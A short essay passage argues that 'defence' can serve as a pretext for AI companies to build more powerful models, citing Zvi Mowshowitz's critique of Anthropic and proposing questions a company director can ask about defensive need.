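Defense can also become an excuse to develop AI faster. A company can say it needs a more powerful model to protect everyone from powerful models, and that claim is hard to refute. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic says it sets an example of responsible practice that other companies then copy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that others copy this too.

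If a company says it needs a more capable model for defense, a director can ask which defensive job the current model can't do. For open-source software in late 2026, a model that finds more flaws would mostly lengthen the backlog of unfixed ones. The company would have a stronger case for a model that could reliably write machine-checked proofs for old code that current models can't handle. Even then, it could use the new model for that work first and wait before using it to build the next one.
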